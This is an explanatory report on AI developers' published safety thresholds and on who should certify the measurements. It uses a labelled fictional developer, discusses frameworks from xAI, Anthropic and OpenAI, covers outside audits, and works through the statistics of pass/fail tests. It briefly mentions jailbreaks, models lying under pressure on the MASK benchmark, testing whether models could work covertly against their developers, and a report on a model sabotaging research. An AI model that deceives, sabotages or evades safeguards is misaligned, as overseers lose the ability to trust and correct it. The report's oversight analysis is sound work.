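# Published safety thresholds of AI developers: whether they bind, and who should certify the measurements

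## Safety frameworks, release decisions and outside checks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and respond to severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or the automation of AI research. Most frameworks describe thresholds, which are points at which the developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or hold a model back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

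These companies are frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as a general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch, or substantially extends one by further training or adding important new tools. A firm that only builds a product on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. The developer controls what the model can do and holds most of the information about its capabilities, which makes outside checks difficult.

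### What a framework contains

METR read the twelve documents and found nine recurring elements, though only half of the companies include all nine.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | 11 |
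| Deployment safeguards | Filters, monitoring, limits on access | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Halting development | Conditions for stopping work on a model | 8 |
| Elicitation | Effort in testing to bring out the most a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often testing takes place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
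| Updating | How the company will revise the document | 12 |

All twelve companies describe safeguards, oversight and revision. Three have no capability thresholds, and five don't discuss elicitation, without which a low test score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. METR counted whether a passage was present, not how good it was. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, so the count may be out of date.

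Most companies describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds leave flexibility while the science is young. METR identifies xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, as the exceptions that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks.

### If-then commitments

Most of these documents are based on if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they aren't ready.

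The primer works through one example in detail. The "if" part, or tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance (the primer suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Under the "then" part, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

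Developers need to protect their models against both jailbreaks and theft. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal training altogether, so a theft would undo even a perfect defence against jailbreaks.

Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, since the second group thinks it will require little beyond some testing. The main weakness is that it is hard to tell when the "if" condition has been met. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would involve novices releasing real weapons, so developers use easier tests. A model that fails an easy test is probably some way from the tripwire, but passing one is much weaker evidence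 that a model has reached it. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards due when tests suggest that the capability is near.

Real clauses are vaguer than the worked example. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. This second clause now applies to a real model, because in *Path to Astra*, dated September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time.

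Not every developer now commits to safety thresholds unconditionally. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer called Alder trains a model called Heron (both are fictional, as are their numbers). Under one clause of Alder's framework, if a model answers at least 60% of 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting as well as an expert would, Alder will not release it until a filter lets through at most 1 in 100 harmful biology requests. The share of questions answered that well is the metric, and 60% is the threshold.

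In the first stage, training, Alder's engineers test unfinished versions of Heron, and Alder decides whether to continue. People outside the company may not know the model exists, but it can already pose risks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI divides its precautions by stage. It uses sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once its own staff use a model, and protection against misuse at scale once the public does.

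Next, Alder's evaluation team puts the 200 questions to the finished Heron, which gets 82 right, or 41%, well below the threshold. A colleague then spends two weeks on better prompts and gives Heron a search tool. The same model now gets 126 right, or 63%, which is above the threshold. Alder's staff chose the questions, marked the answers and judged when they had tried hard enough to raise the score. An outside assessor may also get some days to test Heron at this point, if Alder invites one.

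Because Heron has crossed 60%, the filter now matters. Alder again produces the evidence itself. Its safeguards team sends the filter 1,000 harmful requests, and 30 get through, three times the limit. The team retrains the filter, and on a second run 8 get through, which is below the limit.

The results go to internal review. Here actual companies differ in detail:

- At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership takes the final decision, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.
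- At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.
- At Google DeepMind, release waits until what the company calls the "appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate, a safety case being a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

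In each case, a person or group within the company's own governance makes the final decision. So Alder's executives read the file, accept the recommendation and release Heron.

On the same day, Alder publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card includes the 63% and the 8 in 1,000, but it may omit the 41%, the fortnight of extra prompting or the failed first run of the filter. Omitting them needn't be dishonest, since some details of dangerous-capability tests are themselves dangerous, but a reader can't tell whether the card is merely short or selective. Alder made every decision and produced all the evidence, except what the assessor gathered in any days it had with the model.

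### Four kinds of outside check

People use "third-party testing", "review", "audit" and "certification" almost interchangeably. They answer different questions about Heron.

An outside tester gives Heron tasks and reports what the model does. Such testing can be valuable on its own. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But the tester may learn nothing about how Alder reached its decision.

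A reviewer of evidence works from Alder's file, perhaps without ever using the model, and judges whether the results support the conclusion. The reviewer asks, for example, whether a test of 200 questions was enough and whether anyone tried hard to break the filter. Anthropic's policy describes this kind of review, in which outside reviewers receive a risk report with minimal redactions and publish their view of its reasoning. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

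Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. At Alder, an auditor would need access to test logs and records of the release meeting, and interviews with the people who ran the first filter test.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company followed its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether following the framework would keep the risk down. Alder could comply perfectly with a 60% threshold that should have been 30%. Anthropic has committed to a third-party compliance review roughly once a year, which covers its policy's main procedures but not substantive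 outcomes.

Certification adds authority because an authorised body formally states that the developer meets a written requirement. Someone must first write that requirement and authorise the body. Such certification has existed for years in information security, where Anthropic holds a certificate under the international standard ISO 27001. For safety frameworks, the necessary arrangements are only starting to appear. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that create a compulsory register of AI auditors and a voluntary tier of state-credentialed verifiers, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, and an auditor's credential does not certify that a developer meets any requirement.

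In practice, arrangements often mix these activities. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would have deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers, which is mostly testing. Another, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which is closer to review. ITPro describes nothing in the arrangement that amounts to certification.

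### From the White House to Seoul and after

The first public promises contained no thresholds. In July 2023 several companies accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), to protect unreleased weights, and to publish a report on each significant new release, including the results of safety evaluations. The preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public, but none of the eight commitments names a result that would require a company to wait. A company could find something alarming in its tests, publish it and release the model without breaking any of the commitments.

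If-then commitments came a few months later. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. On 18 December, OpenAI (2023) released a test version of its Preparedness Framework, which limited further deployment or development according to the assessed level of risk.

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to assess whether their models had breached them. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

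This is the strongest common text that the companies have signed on thresholds, but it leaves much undecided. Companies may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which a model runs, so a threshold need not be a number. It "should be possible" to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but the signatories did not agree on who would assess this. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check that the companies follow their frameworks.

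The companies were to publish those frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. METR's December 2025 count includes twelve of the twenty companies. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two others, IBM and Samsung, that published something different.

Governments then began to write the same ideas into rules. Signatories to the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53, also passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the division of labour behind the Californian law, in which companies design the safety practices and disclose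 the evidence, and public bodies verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Under a 2026 White House accord, OpenAI and other developers agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls.

### Whether a threshold binds, and who measures

Does a published safety threshold with a stated rationale change what a developer later releases? Who should measure and certify compliance when the developer supplies the data?

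Whether a threshold binds and who should certify the measurement are separate questions because either safeguard can fail on its own. Alder could be entirely sincere and hold back any model that scored 60% without a working filter. But if its testers stopped at the first result, 41%, it would release Heron with no filter at all. The threshold would have governed the decision, but the measurement would have been wrong. Alternatively, an excellent outside assessor could find the 63% and the 30 requests that slip through, and Alder's executives could ignore those accurate results and release Heron anyway because a competitor had launched the week before.

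Better assessors would fix the first case but not the second. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, says testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Penalties for ignoring a threshold have the opposite limitation, and they would probably also discourage further testing, because the heavier the penalty for a score of 60%, the more reason Alder has to stop at 41%.

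Vague wording weakens both a company's commitment and the outside check on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks and found their commitments too loose to predict what a company would do or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score only 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports some progress since, with fuller frameworks from five large developers, but finds that they still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. Had Alder promised only to keep biological risk "acceptable", the assessor would have had no threshold to compare the 63% result with.

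## What a numerical safety threshold contains and how its number is justified

An assessor can compare a result with Alder's 60% threshold, but outsiders also need to know what Alder measures, how it runs the test, what it must do when a model crosses the threshold, and why the threshold is set at 60%.

| Part | Alder's version | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of laboratory questions that Heron answers as well as an expert | Alder can report whichever quantity looks best |
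| Value | 60% | Nobody can say whether 63% is too high |
| Test protocol | 200 questions, with rules on prompts, tools and marking | Alder can stop at 41% and claim that Heron is below the threshold |
| Required action | No release until the filter lets through at most 1 in 100 harmful requests | Heron crosses the line and nothing has to happen |
| Rationale | None: Alder never explained the 60% or the 1 in 100 | Nobody can judge whether the numbers are safe, or whether a later change makes them worse |

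An assessor can enforce a threshold that has no stated rationale, since checking whether Heron scored 60% doesn't require knowing why Alder chose that figure. But if Alder later raises the threshold to 70%, critics have no stated reasoning against which to judge the change.

A missing protocol is a more immediate problem. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a margin for how much further a model could scale before reaching a dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, so it had no measurement to compare with the value in its policy.

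A metric can also be ambiguous when its number looks plain. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. This could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. About five weeks later Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. The difference is large, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the results. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, so models effectively scale up 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean something like an 81-fold increase in a year.

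### Thresholds on capability, safeguards and risk

Alder's clause contains two thresholds. The 60% threshold is for capability, meaning what Heron can do when testers try hard and its safeguards don't interfere. The 1 in 100 threshold is for safeguard performance, meaning how often the filter fails. Alder could also have set a threshold for risk, such as a limit on how many successful attacks it expects Heron to add each year.

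Risk is what people ultimately care about, but it is harder to measure than capability or the strength of safeguards. Developers can test capability while a model is still in training, though a very capable model may do little harm if its safeguards hold. Safeguard tests are closer to actual use, but a new jailbreak can make a good result out of date.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that developers first set a risk threshold, which limits how much risk is acceptable. Developers would use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those when making decisions. The three consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

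### Deriving a number from a tolerable risk

Here is how Alder might derive its numbers for biological attacks. All the figures are invented.

Suppose ten groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack, and each has a 0.001 chance of success without Heron. The expected number of successes is then 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. Heron with no safeguards would multiply each group's chance by five, which would raise the expected number to 0.05 a year, an increase of 0.04.

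Alder decides to tolerate an addition of at most 0.001 a year. If its safeguards fail in a fraction *f* of attempts, Heron adds 0.04 × *f*. Alder therefore needs *f* to be no more than 0.001 ÷ 0.04, which is 1 in 40. In general:

maximum failure rate = tolerable added risk ÷ (attempts × chance of success × (multiplier − 1))

The same reasoning produces a capability threshold. Heron needs no safeguards if it would add less than 0.001 without them. With ten attempts a year, it stays below that limit as long as the multiplier is below 1.1.

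The answer moves a lot when the inputs do:

| Inputs | Added successes a year without safeguards | Safeguards may fail at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, 0.001 chance, multiplier of 5 | 0.04 | 1 time in 40 |
| 100 attempts instead of 10 | 0.4 | 1 time in 400 |
| 25 attempts instead of 10 | 0.1 | 1 time in 100 |
| Multiplier of 2.8 instead of 5 | 0.018 | 1 time in 18 |
| Chance of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 | 0.004 | 1 time in 4 |

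Alder's limit of 1 in 100 would be right if there were 25 attempts a year and everything else stayed the same. It would be four times too lax with 100 attempts and stricter than necessary with ten. Groups that plan such attacks hide what they are doing, so an estimate of the number of attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the threshold would be wrong by the same factor.

The model's assumptions also favor Alder in several ways. In the model, a safeguard either works completely or fails completely. Failures are counted per attempted attack, whereas Alder's filter test counts them per request, and an attacker can send many requests. The model also covers only one company. If five developers each allowed themselves an extra 0.001 a year, the total would be 0.005.

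The exercise is still worthwhile, but a rationale has to include the assumptions behind the threshold. A critic can dispute "We assume ten attempts a year" but can't assess "We consider 1 in 40 appropriate" without knowing how the developer reached that figure. Stating the assumption also makes it clear when the threshold should change. If police and intelligence agencies start to see 100 attempts a year, the limit ought to tighten to 1 in 400. A developer that publishes the threshold without its inputs could have picked the number first and found assumptions to fit it afterwards.

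Anthropic considered a quantitative target for its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse but decided against it because, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it could not quantify the risk "in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Its policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which it interpreted as a duty to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. Anthropic acknowledged that others might read this to require safeguards that work 100% of the time, or that also cover unlikely paths, but rejected those readings as disproportionately burdensome. That position is reasonable given the table above, but it left the company to decide what its own standard meant just when it had to meet it.

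### xAI's two numbers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took the opposite approach and published numbers. In a draft framework of February, xAI (2025) listed tests of dangerous knowledge with example limits, marked as placeholders, beside reference scores. The example limit on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory skills, was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. On another test, a multiple-choice proxy for hazardous biological knowledge, the example limit was 65%, and the older model GPT-4 had already scored 82.2%.

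A frontier model could hardly stay below such limits unless it refused to answer or a filter blocked its answers. xAI proposed to use them to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, although they look like capability thresholds. Whether a test measures capability or safeguards depends on whether the protocol has the safeguards switched on.

By August the limits on dangerous knowledge had gone, though most of the tests stayed on the list. xAI (2025) now had two criteria for deploying a model:

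- a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie
- an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry queries, from an internal benchmark that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio

The document gave no reason for either value. The MASK figure had appeared in the February draft as "e.g. <50%", so a placeholder seems to have become the criterion. In December xAI (2025) rewrote the document to comply with California's law, kept both numbers and repeated its plan to add more.

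The 1 in 20 is the more useful criterion, because it concerns something that could directly help an attacker. It is a failure rate per query, which is quite different from the failure rate per attack in the formula above. The criterion would match that formula only if the two rates were the same and there were five attempts a year. If each rephrasing of a refused question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would have slightly better than even odds of an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may notice and ban a persistent user, so the true odds could be higher or lower. The benchmark is also internal, so an outsider would need xAI's cooperation to check the rate.

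The MASK criterion is harder to defend. A model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass. xAI used the test as its threshold for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down a model. That is quite different from a chatbot giving in to pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls both thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that complying with them is little evidence of safety.

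The latest version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, contains neither number. xAI (2026) now applies unspecified "acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, and makes its final decision by judging the evidence as a whole, including how reliable the tests were. It has added useful material, such as plans for modelling risk and monitoring models after release. But an outsider can no longer find xAI in breach from a single test result, as was possible under the December version.

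### Anthropic's uplift multiples

Anthropic's best-known numbers come from an experiment rather than a benchmark. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic divided each Claude group's average score by the control group's to get the "uplift".

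According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. A trial result between those figures is inconclusive by itself. Anthropic added that written plans are a weak proxy for a real attack, which also requires materials, persistence and hands-on skill. It said it used a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative.

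This is more of a rationale than xAI gave, but an outsider still can't reproduce the numbers. The odd precision of 2.8 suggests that it was calculated. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) omits the details of Anthropic's threat models so as not to encourage misuse. Anthropic also keeps some of its biological and chemical test thresholds secret, although it shares its full assessment with outside testing partners. The secrecy may well be justified, but inputs such as the assumed number of attackers are probably less sensitive than the attack pathways, and publishing those inputs would let others check at least part of the reasoning.

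The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. In the Opus 4 trial the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores in the other group would have given an uplift of only 4, short of Anthropic's upper limit. Anthropic had an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also out of reach, since it would have required a score of 105%. Only the acceptable level of 2.8, which corresponded to a score of 70%, could be exceeded. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control group, which Anthropic considered too close to rule out the danger. If the control group had averaged 20%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 3.15, above the acceptable level. With groups this small, the control group's average could differ by that much by chance.

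For other tests in the same system card, Anthropic justified its thresholds differently or not at all:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test it used the experts' average of 22.1%. The reason is easy to understand, and an outsider can look the number up. But an earlier Claude model had already passed it, so Anthropic treated the test as saturated, and crossing the threshold no longer had much effect.
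- On longer virology tasks it used two cut-offs. A score below 50% rules out the dangerous capability, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything between calls for further evaluation. The system card has no derivation for either figure.
- On a set of "creative biology" questions it set no clear threshold, because it didn't know what score would correspond to a real danger.

On the virology test, xAI's draft limit was 15% and Anthropic's threshold was 22.1%. The companies were probably measuring different things, since xAI was judging safeguards and Anthropic was testing what its model could do. Comparing the percentages without the protocols would wrongly suggest that xAI was stricter.

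Anthropic also admits a more basic uncertainty about how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, which it estimates with a probabilistic model. Alder would face the same difficulty with its 60%. From the derivation above, Alder can conclude that Heron becomes dangerous when it multiplies an attacker's chance by more than 1.1, but not how many of the 200 questions such a model would get right.

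### How many thresholds are numerical

In METR's comparison, seven of the nine companies with capability thresholds define them mainly in words, and two, xAI and Magic, mainly in numbers. METR compared whole policies and did not count individual thresholds, and even Magic describes its biological threshold in words, as "expert-level guidance" that makes weapons easier to develop or more severe. xAI has now dropped its numbers, so the share of thresholds defined in words is probably higher than seven in nine.

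The verbal thresholds that METR collected depend on adjectives. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Microsoft's is "meaningful uplift". Google DeepMind's comes closest to a threshold on risk, because it refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI, but the amount of additional harm is unspecified.

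Thresholds described in words can still include numbers. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns models that can substitute for scarce experts, of whom there might be hundreds in the world, in making weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. These figures make the danger much clearer, but they don't give testers a score to look for, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

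Anthropic has described its thresholds in words in its policy and given the numbers in its system cards. The policy behind the Opus 4 decision referred to models that could "significantly" help people with basic technical backgrounds to make such weapons, and in the system card Anthropic translated this into a 2.8-fold uplift. This lets Anthropic improve the tests without changing the policy, but it also means the number is not part of the commitment. If a developer publishes a cut-off only alongside the result, outsiders can't tell which came first.

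### What the EU Code requires

The measurable risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice encourage developers to set thresholds they can test, though not necessarily numerical ones. According to the text that METR reproduces, a signatory must define the tiers for each systemic risk in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also use the model's propensities (how it tends to behave), risk estimates or other suitable metrics. There must always be at least one tier that the model has not reached, but the developer decides where to set the tiers.

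METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary company. Its tier for cyberattacks covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than the cost of human experts. The company would test for this by checking whether the model, after serious elicitation, can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of anyone using the model's advanced cyber capabilities.

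METR's example gives a metric, a value, part of a protocol and a required action. Its rationale is that attacks that now need teams of skilled people would become cheap and frequent. This explains why autonomous hacking is dangerous, but not why the threshold has its particular value, since the same rationale would fit four or sixteen hours equally well. METR warns that the safeguards in the example may not be sufficient and does not present the document as a recommendation.

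The tier a model reaches is only one factor in deciding whether it may go ahead. In METR's example, the company compares its results with the tiers, assesses how well its safeguards work, and adds a safety margin for its uncertainty. It proceeds only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. With a margin of ten percentage points, Alder would require the filter once Heron scored 50% instead of 60%.

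xAI's current framework follows the same sequence and borrows some of its terms from the Code. xAI refers to risk tiers, margins and acceptable risk, but doesn't publish what the tiers are or how large a margin it adds. Developers can thus adopt the Code's vocabulary in public without giving the public anything to measure, whatever they may be obliged to show to regulators.

### Numbers against words

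People who favour numbers mostly want to limit a developer's discretion once it has seen the results. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, proposes a series of triggers, fixed in advance, for acting on partial evidence of danger. This would leave less room for motivated reasoning and make decisions in the grey area between thresholds easier to follow. The post's example is a 2026 system card in which Anthropic concluded that a model had reached its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and still introduced protections against both. Anthropic was cautious in this case, but a company that can add safeguards without a trigger can also leave them out, and both decisions would look like the same kind of judgement to outsiders.

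Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, offer a more systematic version in their 2025 framework for managing frontier AI risk. A developer first states its risk tolerance. It then pairs indicators of risk with indicators of control, so that when the model reaches a certain level on a risk indicator, its safeguards must reach a certain level on the matching control indicator. Alder's clause follows this pattern, with 60% as the risk indicator and 1 in 100 as the control indicator, but it doesn't state the risk tolerance that would connect them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* bases its 65 grading criteria on this work, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Those industries can estimate probabilities from long records of failures and near misses. AI developers have almost no comparable records for catastrophic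 misuse, so the numbers anyone can currently put into the method are less reliable than the method itself.

Critics of numerical thresholds therefore worry about false precision, and the tenfold swings in Alder's calculation show that this worry has some basis. A threshold stated in words has the same uncertainty, but it is harder to see. To decide whether a model gives "significant" help, somebody still has to judge how many people would try an attack and how much better they would do with that help. A developer that can't defend 1 in 40 could publish a range, say 1 in 20 to 1 in 400, and aim for the strict end. This would be more honest than a single figure and easier to check than a word like "significant".

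Weak proxies are a more serious problem. If a test has little to do with the danger, a precise threshold on it can do harm, because staying within the threshold looks reassuring. This is the complaint about MASK, and Ho and Berg (2025) raise a similar question about the bioweapons tests behind the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The best available reply is to use each test for a limited purpose. A score below Anthropic's 50% cut-off on virology tasks can rule out a capability, even though a score of 51% wouldn't prove the model dangerous. This works only until models improve enough to exceed the cut-offs on the easy tests, after which only the expensive tests remain informative.

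Judging whether a model has reached a threshold stated in words is slow and difficult. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, notes how much Anthropic relied on human-intensive evaluations when it concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided not to rely on them alone and wrote a separate report on the risk of its model sabotaging its work.

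A developer may also choose a number because its model already passes. There is no direct evidence that xAI did this, but between February and August 2025 it dropped its example limits on dangerous knowledge, several of which existing models had already exceeded, and kept the lenient MASK limit. Such suspicion is hard to dispel afterward. A developer can reduce it by publishing the threshold and its derivation before testing, or by tying the value to something it doesn't control, such as the average score of experts. An outside reference point can still become obsolete, as the virology test did, and then somebody has to choose a new one.

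Numbers seem most useful for safeguards, where developers can run a test thousands of times and the result shows fairly directly what an attacker would get. For capabilities, developers probably have to describe the danger in words for now, but they can still commit in advance to the test results that would require them to act. Without that commitment, the decision to act depends on who makes the judgement. Anthropic concedes that its flexible approach has this drawback, since one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it suggests that third parties should ultimately determine which safety arguments are adequate.

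## How a measurement becomes a pass or a fail

Alder's filter let through 8 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 0.8%. The limit was 1%, so Alder counted that as a pass. But the 1,000 requests are a sample of what attackers might send, and safety depends on the true rate, which is the share the filter would let through of an unlimited number of similar requests. A filter with a true rate of 1.2% is over the limit, yet about a third of the time it would let through 10 or fewer of 1,000 requests and pass.

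Statisticians allow for this with a confidence bound. For 8 failures in 1,000, the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%. If the true rate were higher than that, 8 or fewer failures would turn up less than 5% of the time. Since 1.4% is above 1%, Alder hasn't shown that its filter meets the limit, which would have required 4 failures or fewer. Under that stricter rule, a filter over the limit would pass less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that a filter that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

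### How many trials a limit needs

When a result is close to the limit, it takes a very large sample to show that the model passes. Suppose a criterion like xAI's former one requires a dishonesty rate below 50%, and a model is dishonest on 49% of 1,000 items. The upper bound on its rate is about 51.6%, so the result doesn't establish a rate below 50%. To pass, the model would have to be dishonest on 473 items or fewer. A measured rate of 49% would be enough only if the test had roughly 6,800 items.

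Rare failures are a different problem, because a test may not find any. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show a rate below *p*, the developer needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

| Limit | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

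Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared requirements like these with eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. If a model had no failures on the 520 adversarial prompts in AdvBench, the result would show only that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 174. That limit is useful for common harms but nearly useless for a harm that would be catastrophic at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

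A small sample can also cause a model that is within the limit to fail. With 200 queries and a limit of 5%, a model passes only with 4 or fewer failures. A model with a true rate of 2%, well within the limit, would pass only about 63% of the time. A looser rule that accepted up to 10 failures in 200 would rarely reject this model, but it would also accept a model with a true rate of 6% about a third of the time. Only a larger sample reduces both errors. With 1,000 queries, the stricter rule would allow 38 failures, and the model with a true rate of 2% would almost always pass.

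These figures assume that each trial is independent. Suppose Alder wrote its 1,000 harmful requests by rephrasing 40 basic ones in 25 ways each. A filter that misses one version of a request will probably miss others. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction makes the 1,000 requests equivalent to about 294 independent ones. Even with no failures, that is just short of the 299 needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

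A model may also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Running each prompt several times helps, but the developer then has to specify whether it is counting prompts or responses. In one test of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a problem on 4 of the prompts. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, and a reader can't calculate the rate per response from those figures.

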